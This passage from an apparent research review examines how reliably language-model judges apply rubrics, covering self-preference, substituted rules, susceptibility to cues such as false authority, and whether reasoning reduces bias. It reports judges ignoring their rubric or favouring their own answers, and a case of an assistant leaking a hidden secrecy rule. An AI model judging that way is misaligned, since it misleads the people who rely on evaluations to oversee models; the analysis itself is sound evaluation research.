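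Other experiments give little reason to expect reasoning to reduce self-preference much. Yang and colleagues tried reasoning with four judges that strongly favoured themselves, and their self-preference sometimes rose slightly. On yes-or-no items, more reasoning effort did not lower GPT-5's ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to between 1.55 and 1.63 with reasoning, while its accuracy improved from 84% to 92%. The confidence intervals overlap, and a ratio can also rise because a judge's mistakes about other models' answers fall faster than its mistakes about its own. A judge can therefore make fewer mistakes about both and still look more biased.

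Models trained to reason are not clearly less biased toward their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* compared three judges built on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary assistant gave itself a win rate 2.6 percentage points higher than the majority standard did. The gap was 4.8 points for one reasoning model and 0.6 for the other, QwQ-32B. With 500 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. QwQ-32B also had little room to overrate itself, since the standard already gave it 92.4% of the wins.

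### A strong rule or missing knowledge

In Reason's terms, self-preference could come from the rule "familiar means good". Developers train a model to write answers that people rate highly, so text that resembles its own will usually be decent, and the rule should work especially well for a capable model. In maths, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference was justified, so the rule would seldom lead to the wrong choice there. A rule that succeeds so often should be strong, and a judge that follows it should be hard to dissuade in the exceptions. Harmful rates rise among stronger models, as one would expect of a strong-but-wrong rule.

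The rival explanation is that the judge does not know enough to see its error, which would make this a knowledge-based mistake. It also explains why strong models have high harmful rates, because the questions they still fail are the ones where they lack knowledge. Unlike the first explanation, it predicts that a judge will accept another model's wrong answer as readily as its own, and most of the measured effect fits that prediction once the baseline is accounted for. It also fits the finding that reasoning helps less on factual questions, since a judge can recheck a calculation but cannot deduce a fact it never learned.

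In an additional check, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacement answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's own, so a false belief about the result should favour both equally. Eight of eleven judges showed no preference for their own version, but Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still preferred theirs by 8 to 13 points. Those three were responding to the wording or the intermediate steps. The rule "familiar means good" describes them reasonably well, but it doesn't describe the nine judges in Yang and colleagues' study that marked their own answers down.

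A stricter test would start with a wrong answer that another model wrote and the judge reliably rejects. The judge would restate the answer in its own words, keeping the error, and then grade the new version several times. If it accepted the restated answer each time, missing knowledge could not be the reason, because the judge had already found the error in the original.

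## Misapplied rubrics

Self-preference can persist even when a judge only has to answer exact yes-or-no questions, so clear criteria alone do not make a judge reliable. Judges also make errors at every step of applying a rubric: working out what each item requires, finding the relevant evidence, deciding whether that evidence is enough and, if there are several items, combining the results into a verdict.

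### Accuracy on single items

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests the first three steps with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items pairs a model's output with one requirement, and the judge marks whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items the output is a research report, and these average about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843 it is a trajectory, the full record of a coding agent's work, and these average 49,400 tokens.

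The researchers first removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A demand for the most up-to-date information, for instance, has no definite answer unless the task fixes a date. Two groups of people then labelled every remaining item independently, with instructions to accept paraphrases, add no requirements of their own and pass an item only on positive evidence. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, and the researchers rechecked the evidence for the rest.

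The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items that a judge passes and the share of unmet items that it fails:

BA = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Here TP and TN are correct passes and correct failures, and FP and FN are wrong passes and wrong failures. Each score is an average over four categories of items. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the trajectories meet 83% of the coding items. A judge that always answered "yes" would be right on 83% of them but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

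The table shows seven of the 18 judges and both groups of annotators.

| Judge or group | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
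| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judge on reports scored 94.7 and the best on trajectories scored 89.4, close to the human references of 94.5 and 90.5. Each reference is the average of two groups, which differed widely on trajectories: the hired annotators beat GPT-5.4 by 5 points, while the internal group did worse than it. The comparison also favours people, because any answer the two groups agreed on was counted as correct. If both groups made the same mistake, a judge that got the item right would lose points.

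When scoring trajectories, judges had the most trouble with items about tool use and about system or project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tools. Checking a rule about tools can require inspecting every tool call in a very long record, a problem Reason calls informational overload.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, found much lower scores on shorter outputs, mainly because they selected for difficulty. They had four judges check a large pool of items from instruction-following benchmarks and kept only the items on which the judges disagreed. The judges then checked each of these items separately, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed formed an easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the judges' arguments, and the 1,452 items on which those two models agreed formed a hard set.

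On the hard set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 55.7% and o3 had 84.8%. The set contains only items on which four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed, so those four together cannot average more than 75% correct. The labels are also biased towards o3, which helped to set them. In a check of 160 items, people agreed with 85% of the labels.

RubricEval is more useful for showing which items are hard. Most judges did relatively badly on format, general quality, staying on topic, completing the task and staying in character. Reason's account of under-specification would predict difficulty with the last four, because they lack a clear-cut standard. Format usually has one, and it was the easiest category for most judges in RuVerBench's research reports.

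### Partial evidence and added requirements

Peng and colleagues compared the judges' justifications with human ones and found two main failures. In partial satisfaction, the judge treats evidence for part of a rubric item as if it met the whole item. In requirement expansion, the judge demands something the item does not contain.

One item required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its findings on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that instead gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. The row was full, and full rows usually contain the required information. Another item required all information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the report because it declared that period, and missed older evidence inside it. This fits what Reason calls redundancy, a cause of error. Reports usually keep to their declared scope,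 so a judge can come to rely on the declaration instead of checking the content.

Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error. It failed an answer that described GitHub's filter for code that matches public code, because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. The annotators accepted the description.

The same judge can be too strict on one kind of task and too lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict with trajectories, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, but accepted near matches in reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive with trajectories and strict with reports. Three of the leading judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors, which fits poorly with Reason's idea of error traps, situations that lead different people to make the same mistake.

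Some of these errors are disagreements about how literally to take a rubric item. One project rule required the agent to read a file before editing it, and the agent edited a file it had just created. Gemini passed it on the grounds that the agent already knew the contents, but the human label was "no". The annotators applied the rule literally, though many programmers would side with Gemini, which followed the rule's apparent purpose.

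### When a familiar norm replaces the item

Peng and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a condensed version of a real case. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets from a settings file or mention this rule to the user. The user asks it to paste a key for a payment service. The assistant refuses, saying that the workspace has a strict rule called SECRETS_MUST_NOT_BE_EXPOSED. The rubric item asks whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered "yes" because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets.

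The judge gave a true reason but answered a different question, whether the key stayed secret. The two questions usually have the same answer, since an assistant that obeys one hidden instruction will normally obey the next. Refusing to hand over a key is also a familiar sign of good behaviour. The judge had looked in the right place, because the countersign was the name of the rule and appeared in the same sentence as the refusal.

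In another case, a rubric item required all user-visible output to be in Chinese. The user wrote in English, and the agent replied in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the reply because it matched the user's language. Replying in the user's language is right in nearly every conversation, and a model probably gets far more practice with that norm than with instructions to the contrary. The item described the case exactly, which should have favored it in Reason's competition between rules, but DeepSeek still applied the stronger general norm.

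This error is a substituted rule, in which the judge applies a different rule from the one in its prompt. The judges in *Judging Against the Reference* did something similar when they followed their training instead of the supplied reference. That study created the conflicts deliberately and covered only question answering. RuVerBench's case comes from an ordinary coding rubric, but it is a single example that the researchers picked.

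Whoever writes a rubric needs to know that the judge will apply it, even when the reference is false and ignoring it seems sensible. A judge that decides for itself which instructions to follow will also ignore correct ones.

### Stricter prompts and longer checklists

Peng and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt on a fifth of the benchmark. In the flexible version, they told judges to accept equivalent wording, and in the strict version, to pass an item only if the output met it explicitly and completely. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy from the default prompt, in points.

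| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. On trajectories, the two weakest judges did gain most from strictness, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points. A simpler explanation is that strictness helps judges that accept partial evidence and harms those that already add requirements. The figures are also sensitive to individual verdicts. If the subset has the same share of unmet items as the full benchmark, it contains only about 29 unmet coding items, and changing the verdict on one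 of them would typically move the overall score by almost 2 points.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge whether each of 600 answers was accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. The prompts seem mostly to have replaced wrong passes with wrong failures.

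Asking about several rubric items in one call saves money because the judge reads the output only once. In RuVerBench, this batching had little consistent effect on accuracy for research reports, with changes between +2.3 and −6.5 points. On trajectories, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two items per call, and every judge lost accuracy with four or five. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five items, which would take it from its usual 81 to about chance. Inattention alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The judge may have attached verdicts to the wrong items or written output that the software could not read, which the benchmark replaces with a random verdict.

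RubricEval found a steadier benefit from checking items one by one. When GPT-4.1 wrote a rationale before each verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% with this method and 70.4% when it worked through the whole checklist at once. Without a rationale, the figures were 75.5% and 63.4%. Three judges also scored the same answers from one model. When they used whole checklists and no rationale, the share of criteria they marked as met ranged from 55% to 80%. The range narrowed to 62% to 74% when they checked items one by one with a rationale.

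### From criterion scores to an overall verdict

Many rubrics ask for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely the verdict follows the scores. Four judges compared answers to the 500 questions of a benchmark called Arena-Hard Auto. They rated which answer was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, each time on a five-step scale. For comparison i, with criterion scores f and overall verdict o, the researchers fitted the regression

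oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ

and a second version that added squares and products of the scores. Schematic adherence is the R² of the version that fits better, which is the share of the variance in overall verdicts that the judge's own criterion scores explain.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reports adherence scores for four judges, ranging from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning off to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's score rose to 0.29. All four judges are small or old by current standards, so newer ones may do better.

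A judge with an adherence of 0.10 may still be following its rubric. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count in the question's field, but the regression uses one set of weights for all questions. Suppose a judge follows its instructions perfectly and decides half of the questions purely on correctness and the other half purely on style. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, its adherence is (1 + ρ)/2, which is only 0.5 when the scores are uncorrelated.

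This explanation is weaker if scores on the criteria are correlated. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If the scores correlate that strongly on individual comparisons, the formula gives more than 0.96, and changing weights could not account for an adherence of 0.10.

Other features of the experiment could lower adherence. Judges had to default to a tie when uncertain, so a judge could report small differences on the criteria but no overall winner. When the software could not extract a judge's answer, it recorded "no preference", so a model that formats its output badly would appear to disregard its rubric. Random variation in the verdicts has the same effect.

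A judge can also have high adherence without applying the rubric carefully. The judges gave all six ratings in a single response, so a judge could have scored every criterion to match a general impression. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters. The correlations suggest something like it, because a correct answer need not be concise or well written.

### Rubrics that leave the winner open

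A judge can score every criterion correctly and still lack the information to choose between two answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) illustrates this with a question about getting to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way in at most 12 words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four features, so each answer meets two, but it doesn't say how to weight them. If A's criteria were weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A would win by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights would make B win by the same margin.

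Let xₖ be 1 if only A meets criterion k, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. The rubric supports A only if Σ wₖxₖ is positive for every set of weights w that the rubric allows. Silent value completion occurs when a judge declares a winner without this support and doesn't state the extra assumption it used to reach that verdict.

In the main test, six open models with reasoning switched off saw only which answer had won on each of five criteria, so they could not misread the text. The prompt let them name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and it banned weights, priorities and majority votes. All six models were right on every pair with a clear winner and every pair with equal results. On the 1,345 pairs where each answer won on at least one criterion, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

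The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same answer both times, always the one that had won more criteria. The judges were using the banned majority vote. When the criteria split evenly, no judge chose the same answer in both orders, and any choice a judge made went to the answer shown first. Position also explains most errors by GLM-4-9B, the worst of the six judges. It chose the same position in both orders on 766 pairs and the same answer on only 176.

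With reasoning on, three open judges broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. GPT-6.1 Sol read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. Under the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the rubric did not mention trade-offs, it named one in 176 of 400 judgments, 119 of them without stating an assumption. Its own criterion results showed a conflict every time, so it had not overlooked the conflicts. The change of format between the two conditions may have contributed to the difference.

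When a rubric doesn't specify how to weigh its criteria, it is debatable whether a judge makes a mistake by choosing its own weighting, since it needs one to pick the better of two answers. The judge is at fault, though, if it doesn't state the weighting it assumed, because readers then can't tell the rubric author's priorities from the judge's.

Errors in scoring the criteria may matter more than errors in combining the scores. On 23 pairs where four human raters all agreed that the criteria conflicted, four reasoning judges named a winner in 36% to 86% of their valid verdicts, despite the explicit rule. All of those verdicts followed from the judge's own criterion scores. Human raters also differ mainly in how they score the criteria. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that rater's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to the other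 raters' average scores.

The order of a rubric's tests can also determine a judge's results. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) used a judge to sort models' failures into categories by applying a series of tests in a fixed order and giving each failure one label. The most common failure everywhere appeared to be noticing a necessary part of a problem and later dropping it. But half of the failures fitted more than one category, so their labels depended on which test came first. Swapping two tests changed the most common label for 11 of 12 models. The paper attributes the problem to the procedure rather than the judge, which had applied it as written.

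### Level descriptions read literally

Human raters often know more about a scale than its written description contains. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used seven sets of texts that people had rated on ordered levels. On six of the sets, three LLM judges and the typed decision model Jev gave lower ratings on average than people did.

The gap was widest for essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of their ratings at the top two levels, while none of the LLM judges put more than 4.2% there. The LLM judges matched the human label 14% to 30% of the time, whereas individual raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time. The top level for grammar describes a native-like command of English. Read literally, that would exclude almost every learner, but an experienced rater might still give the top level to the best learner essays.

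This explanation is exploratory because the researchers arrived at it after looking at the errors. The judges may also all be reluctant to award top marks, or have picked up the same habits from similar training data. Nearly half of the essay labels fell midway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which accounts for part of the gap. On the other six sets, the raters' instructions may have included conventions that were missing from the judges' version of the rubric. Perplexity Decider is an exception. One version of it matched the human labels on 51% of the essay ratings, about as often as a human rater did. It may have learned how people use such scales from the many human labels in its training data, but the study does not explain the result. Giving judges sample essays for each level would test the researchers' explanation directly.

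The judges seem too literal here, but not literal enough with the Chinese output. This may be because a strong norm competed with the text in the Chinese case, while a judge that has never seen essays graded on this scale has little besides the text to rely on.

### What kinds of error these are

These errors fall into four groups, with different remedies.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Examples |
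|---|---|---|
| Misapplied good rule | A sign that usually goes with meeting the item stands in for it | The full table row, the declared period, the refusal that names a hidden rule |
| Substituted rule | The judge applies a rule other than the one in the prompt | The user's language instead of Chinese, a majority vote despite a ban |
| Bad rule | The rubric itself is faulty or incomplete | Criteria without weights, tests whose order decides the label, levels without the raters' conventions |
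| Plain oversight | The judge misses evidence that it could have recognised | Repetitive tests deep in a trajectory |

The last example comes from an item that required an agent to combine similar software tests into one. GPT-5.4, the judge, saw that the agent had combined some of the tests, but it missed others that still repeated each other. This mistake could equally be a misapplied good rule, if the judge took a few good examples as evidence for the rest. The leaked instruction is also a borderline case, because the judge relied on a familiar sign and so answered a different question.

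Justifications alone cannot settle such cases. RuVerBench's error analysis also does not establish which individual errors recur, although GPT-OSS-120B got about a fifth of the coding items wrong in most of nine repeated runs. Simple follow-up questions would help. If a judge can name the rule that the assistant revealed but still passes the refusal, it did not overlook the evidence. If the user writes in French and the judge passes French output even though the item still demands Chinese, it is following the norm of replying in the user's language instead of the rubric.

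## Whether reasoning before the verdict reduces the errors

There are two hypotheses about how reasoning before the verdict affects a judge's errors. According to the noticing hypothesis, reasoning lets the judge find countersigns that a quick verdict misses, such as a leaked rule in a refusal. According to the elaboration hypothesis, the judge has already replaced the rubric with a rule of its own, so a cue sets the verdict at the start and the reasoning only builds an argument for it.

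If reasoning helps judges notice countersigns (evidence that a rule doesn't apply), it should help most when the countersign is in the text, as with padding that repeats a point, and hardly at all when it isn't, as with a well-made fake reference. If reasoning only elaborates on the judge's first impression, surface cues should keep their influence however long the judge reasons. The effect of reasoning may also depend on the cue, since people rarely question an intuition when there is no strong competing one.

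Researchers have tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on or off in one model, by varying how much one model does, and by comparing a model trained to reason with a different model that isn't. In the last comparison, one model may resist cues better because of its size or training data rather than its reasoning. The first two can also give different results, because a model that benefits from some reasoning may not benefit from more.

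### Switching reasoning on

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small judges from the Qwen 3 family, which can answer directly or write out their thinking first. Their main test of cues used the 4-billion-parameter version on 1,000 samples from RewardBench. They swapped the order of the answers, padded the worse one, or claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them. They also added notes that named an answer's author (such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert"), gave the author a social identity, or mentioned the author's work at an animal shelter. The judge kept an average of 85% of its verdicts with thinking off and 91% with thinking on. When the worse answer was padded, it kept 73.9% and 83.5%, respectively.

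Thinking did not always make the judge more consistent. When a note named the author, the judge kept 83.7% of its verdicts on hard chat questions with thinking and 85.7% without it, although the paper reports gains of 5 to 12 points in this category.

A bigger problem is that Jayarao and colleagues did not report how often the judge changed its verdict when given the same prompt again, though both modes generated text with some randomness. Suppose the judge would have repeated 90% of its verdicts on identical prompts with thinking off, and 96% with thinking on. Verdict changes beyond those caused by randomness would then be about 5 per 100 in both modes, and the whole improvement would come from steadier verdicts.

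The animal shelter note is a rough substitute for the missing repetition, because irrelevant details changed few verdicts beyond chance in tests by Lukassen and colleagues. The last two columns of the table show the changes after each other cue minus the changes after this note. For padding, the subtraction uses only hard chat and reasoning questions, where the study padded answers.

| Cue | Changed per 100, thinking off | Changed per 100, thinking on | Beyond the irrelevant note, off | Beyond the irrelevant note, on |
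|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on the worse answer | 26.1 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Answers swapped | 16.6 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Claimed majority | 13.4 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Social identity | 12.2 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Author's name | 8.8 | 6.8 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant note | 10.8 | 6.2 | | |

Measured this way, thinking more than halved the effect of order but reduced the effect of padding by only one point. The result for order makes sense if undecided judges default to position, since a judge that works through both answers should be undecided less often. The result for padding fits poorly with the noticing hypothesis, because the judge could see the repetition. These are small differences in one small model, and the irrelevant note may have had some effect itself. Still, much of the apparent resistance to cues could come from verdicts being steadier in general.

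Without cues, thinking raised the judge's average accuracy from 79% to 90%. On safety questions, however, adding a rubric without thinking raised accuracy from 84% to 95%, while thinking without a rubric raised it only to 88%. Thinking could not make up for the missing criteria, as with rubrics that omit a trade-off.

Reasoning can also remove one cue's influence but leave another's. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models for verdicts on moral dilemmas and varied the order of the options separately from the words that expressed the verdict. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, maximum reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's pull towards the last option from 0.13 to 0.02, but its pull towards one of the answer words persisted. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for giving an affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 with more reasoning, but the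 usual check, which only reverses the question, showed no change. A judge that answers yes-or-no rubric items could have the same biases.

### Letters chosen regardless of content

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, studied models that pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. They posed each of 18 dilemmas between two values, such as loyalty and fairness, 40 times and swapped the options in half of the runs. A model counts as locked on a dilemma if its most frequent letter is the same in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription client. Through the developer interface, it was locked on 39%, and on 22% with reasoning enabled.

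Reasoning was off in both of the first two conditions, so it doesn't explain the fall from 0.61 to 0.39. That fall came with the change of client, which probably brought a different hidden prompt. The fall from 0.39 to 0.22, or from seven dilemmas to four, came when reasoning was turned on, but Opus wrote out reasoning on only 18% of the prompts in that condition.

Chance also complicates that last step. A model with no preference between the options would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas, because its most frequent letter would sometimes match by accident. Opus was barely above this level, at 39%, so with reasoning it may have formed more definite preferences between the options rather than given up a habit of picking one letter. DeepSeek-V4-Flash provides stronger evidence of a habit, since it was locked on all 18 dilemmas through one client. It was locked on four with reasoning enabled,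 but that run also used a different client.

### Reasoning models and their closest relatives

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to various cues than judges without advanced reasoning. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the three models differ from the others in much more than reasoning.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, made a closer comparison by choosing related models. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version that had learned to reason from R1's output. GPT-4o was a fifth judge with no reasoning counterpart. The judges compared answers from four preference datasets and answered ten-option multiple-choice questions in four subjects. The second task is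 closer to answering a question than to judging, but it shows whether a false claim can displace a correct answer.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the prompt claimed that a majority or an authority supported a wrong answer. A negative figure is a gain. The datasets are Emerton, Orca, Py and Truthy, in that order, and the subjects are maths, chemistry, history and psychology.

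| Model | Trained to reason | False majority, four preference datasets | False authority, four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 45, 36, 30, 19 | 27, 31, 18, 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 36, 17, 16, 13 | 3, 13, 17, 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 56, 32, 30, 28 | 12, 20, 17, 6 |
| Llama trained on R1's output | Yes | 44, 35, 12, 20 | 19, 2, 32, 26 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11, 7, 7, 4 | 10, 15, −1, 2 |

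In Wang and colleagues' tests of majority claims, R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four datasets, and the reasoning version of Llama lost less than the original on three. These comparisons within each family contradict the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are no more robust to such claims than other models. The conclusion holds only if all the models are pooled, which gives an average loss of 24 points for the reasoning models and 25 for the others. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, lost the least and lowers the average for the others. Its result also shows that a judge can resist a false majority without lengthy reasoning.

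The results for false authority were less consistent. R1 lost far less accuracy than V3 in maths and chemistry, but about the same in history and psychology. This fits the noticing hypothesis, because a model that can work out an answer can check the authority's answer against its own, and R1 answered 94% of the maths questions correctly without the cue. As with self-preference, reasoning helped less on questions that depend on remembered facts. The two Llama models fit this explanation less well. In history, the reasoning version's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.29, while the original's fell only from 0.69 to 0.52, so the reasoning training may have made the model more likely to defer to authority, or less confident in the facts it recalls.

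On the preference datasets, attaching a false authority to the worse answer often left accuracy unchanged or raised it. R1 gained 13 points on one dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation made R1 check more thoroughly, but GPT-4o gained 14 points without extended reasoning. Both models may have counted the citation against the answer, as newer judges do.

The study has no repetition baseline either, and its results without cues vary a lot. Before any cue, V3's accuracy on the Emerton dataset is 0.54 in the authority experiment and 0.70 in the majority experiment, and the reasoning version of Llama has an accuracy between 0.37 and 0.57 in maths. In chemistry, this version of Llama kept 42% of its answers after a false authority appeared, but its accuracy changed by 2 points, which suggests that many of the changes had little to do with the cue. Wang and colleagues ran every experiment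 three times and averaged the results, so they could have calculated a consistency rate from the repetitions.

One table may also contain a copying error, because under majority claims each reasoning model has exactly the same three figures for history as for psychology. The comparison between R1 and V3 on the preference datasets is therefore more reliable than any result for a single subject.

### Phrases that imitate reflection

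Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning models favoured the last answer. They suggest this comes from training examples, which usually start with reasoning and end with a conclusion, so a model may treat whatever comes later as better considered. To test the idea, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek models then chose the later answer more often.

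A judge that favors the answer after a phrase like "wait" could be misapplying a good rule, in Reason's terms. In a reasoning model's own writing, such a phrase often comes before a correction, so it makes sense to trust what follows. But when the phrase appears between two answers by different authors, it isn't evidence that either is better. Replacing it with an irrelevant sentence would show whether the effect depends on the imitation of reflection or whether any interruption produces it.

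Training to reason at length is unlikely to be the main cause of the preference for the second answer, because V3 has a stronger preference than R1. V3's accuracy was 34 points higher on average when the better answer came second, compared with 11 points for R1. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity between the two models to training data that the DeepSeek models share.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found a related preference when a model judged its own conclusions. They recorded the answer Qwen3-8B favoured partway through its reasoning and its final answer. When the two differed, they asked the model to choose between them, without labels and in balanced order. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. On reasoning problems about short stories, it never chose the intermediate answer when that answer was correct. Shen and Yao see this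 as a preference for longer reasoning, but the model may also have repeated the error that led it to the final answer.

### Asking the judge to check itself

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies that change only the prompt. In the first, they warned the judge about all four cues in the study, telling it, for example, not to let popular opinion sway it. In the second, they asked it to reflect on its reasoning and correct any bias it found, without naming a cue. In the third, they gave it five worked examples of judging correctly despite a cue. They tested these remedies on the Truthy and chemistry datasets, which they describe as the most vulnerable, although majority claims did less damage on Truthy than on the other preference datasets.

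The table gives the average accuracy of the five judges in per cent. The columns for the remedies show accuracy with the cue present.

| Cue and questions | No cue | Cue | Warning | Self-reflection | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, Truthy | 64 | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| False majority, chemistry | 50 | 50 | 48 | 58 | 54 |
| False authority, Truthy | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 78 |
| False authority, chemistry | 55 | 39 | 53 | 55 | 51 |

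The warning seems to work well against a false majority on Truthy, where it recovered all the lost accuracy. But some of the remedies' gains cannot come from resisting the cue. False authority lowered the judges' accuracy on Truthy by only one point, yet the examples raised it by 14. In chemistry, a false majority had not lowered accuracy on average, yet self-reflection raised it by 8 points. The remedies may have made the judges more accurate in general, or the differences may be noise. Running each remedy on prompts without a cue would help distinguish a general improvement from greater resistance to the cue.

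The figures also do not support the claim that self-reflection works particularly well for reasoning models. Across the four rows, it raised accuracy by an average of 9 points for the two reasoning models and 8 for the other three. None of the remedies helped much with position bias, where average changes ranged from −5 to +4 points.

### More reasoning from the same model

Raising a model's reasoning limit or effort setting does not always make it reason more. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit because the service converted all three limits into the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5%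 of calls at low effort. A study that reports only the setting may therefore be comparing nearly equal amounts of reasoning.

Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used. The models made 30 managerial decisions, each with and without an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it. Bias did not reliably fall as reasoning increased in any of the four reasoning models. An irrelevant number still shifted the models' answers by an average of 16% of the scale. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced this shift on all five relevant decisions, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction just missed statistical significance. Five decisions per bias are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the models rarely reasoned for more than a few thousand tokens.

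*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that more reasoning can weaken the effect of an instruction to pursue profit. In a preliminary experiment, the instruction shifted o4-mini's decisions by about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but by only 3 at high effort. Each condition had just ten trials, and models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level.

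Won and colleagues found no effect on letter choice when they raised the effort of a later model, Claude Opus 5, from low to maximum. The share of prompts on which it reasoned rose from 0% to 22%, but it was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas at every level. This doesn't contradict their result for Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 was locked on only one dilemma at the lowest setting and had almost no room to improve.

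In these experiments, models make decisions rather than judge answers, so the results show only indirectly how a judge would respond. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) varied reasoning effort in real judging but added no cues. The judges compared each proof with a reference solution and passed or failed it, and Grayzel measured how often they agreed with human experts. At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs. About four times as much reasoning changed ten of its decisions and quadrupled the cost, but agreement stayed at 84.0%.

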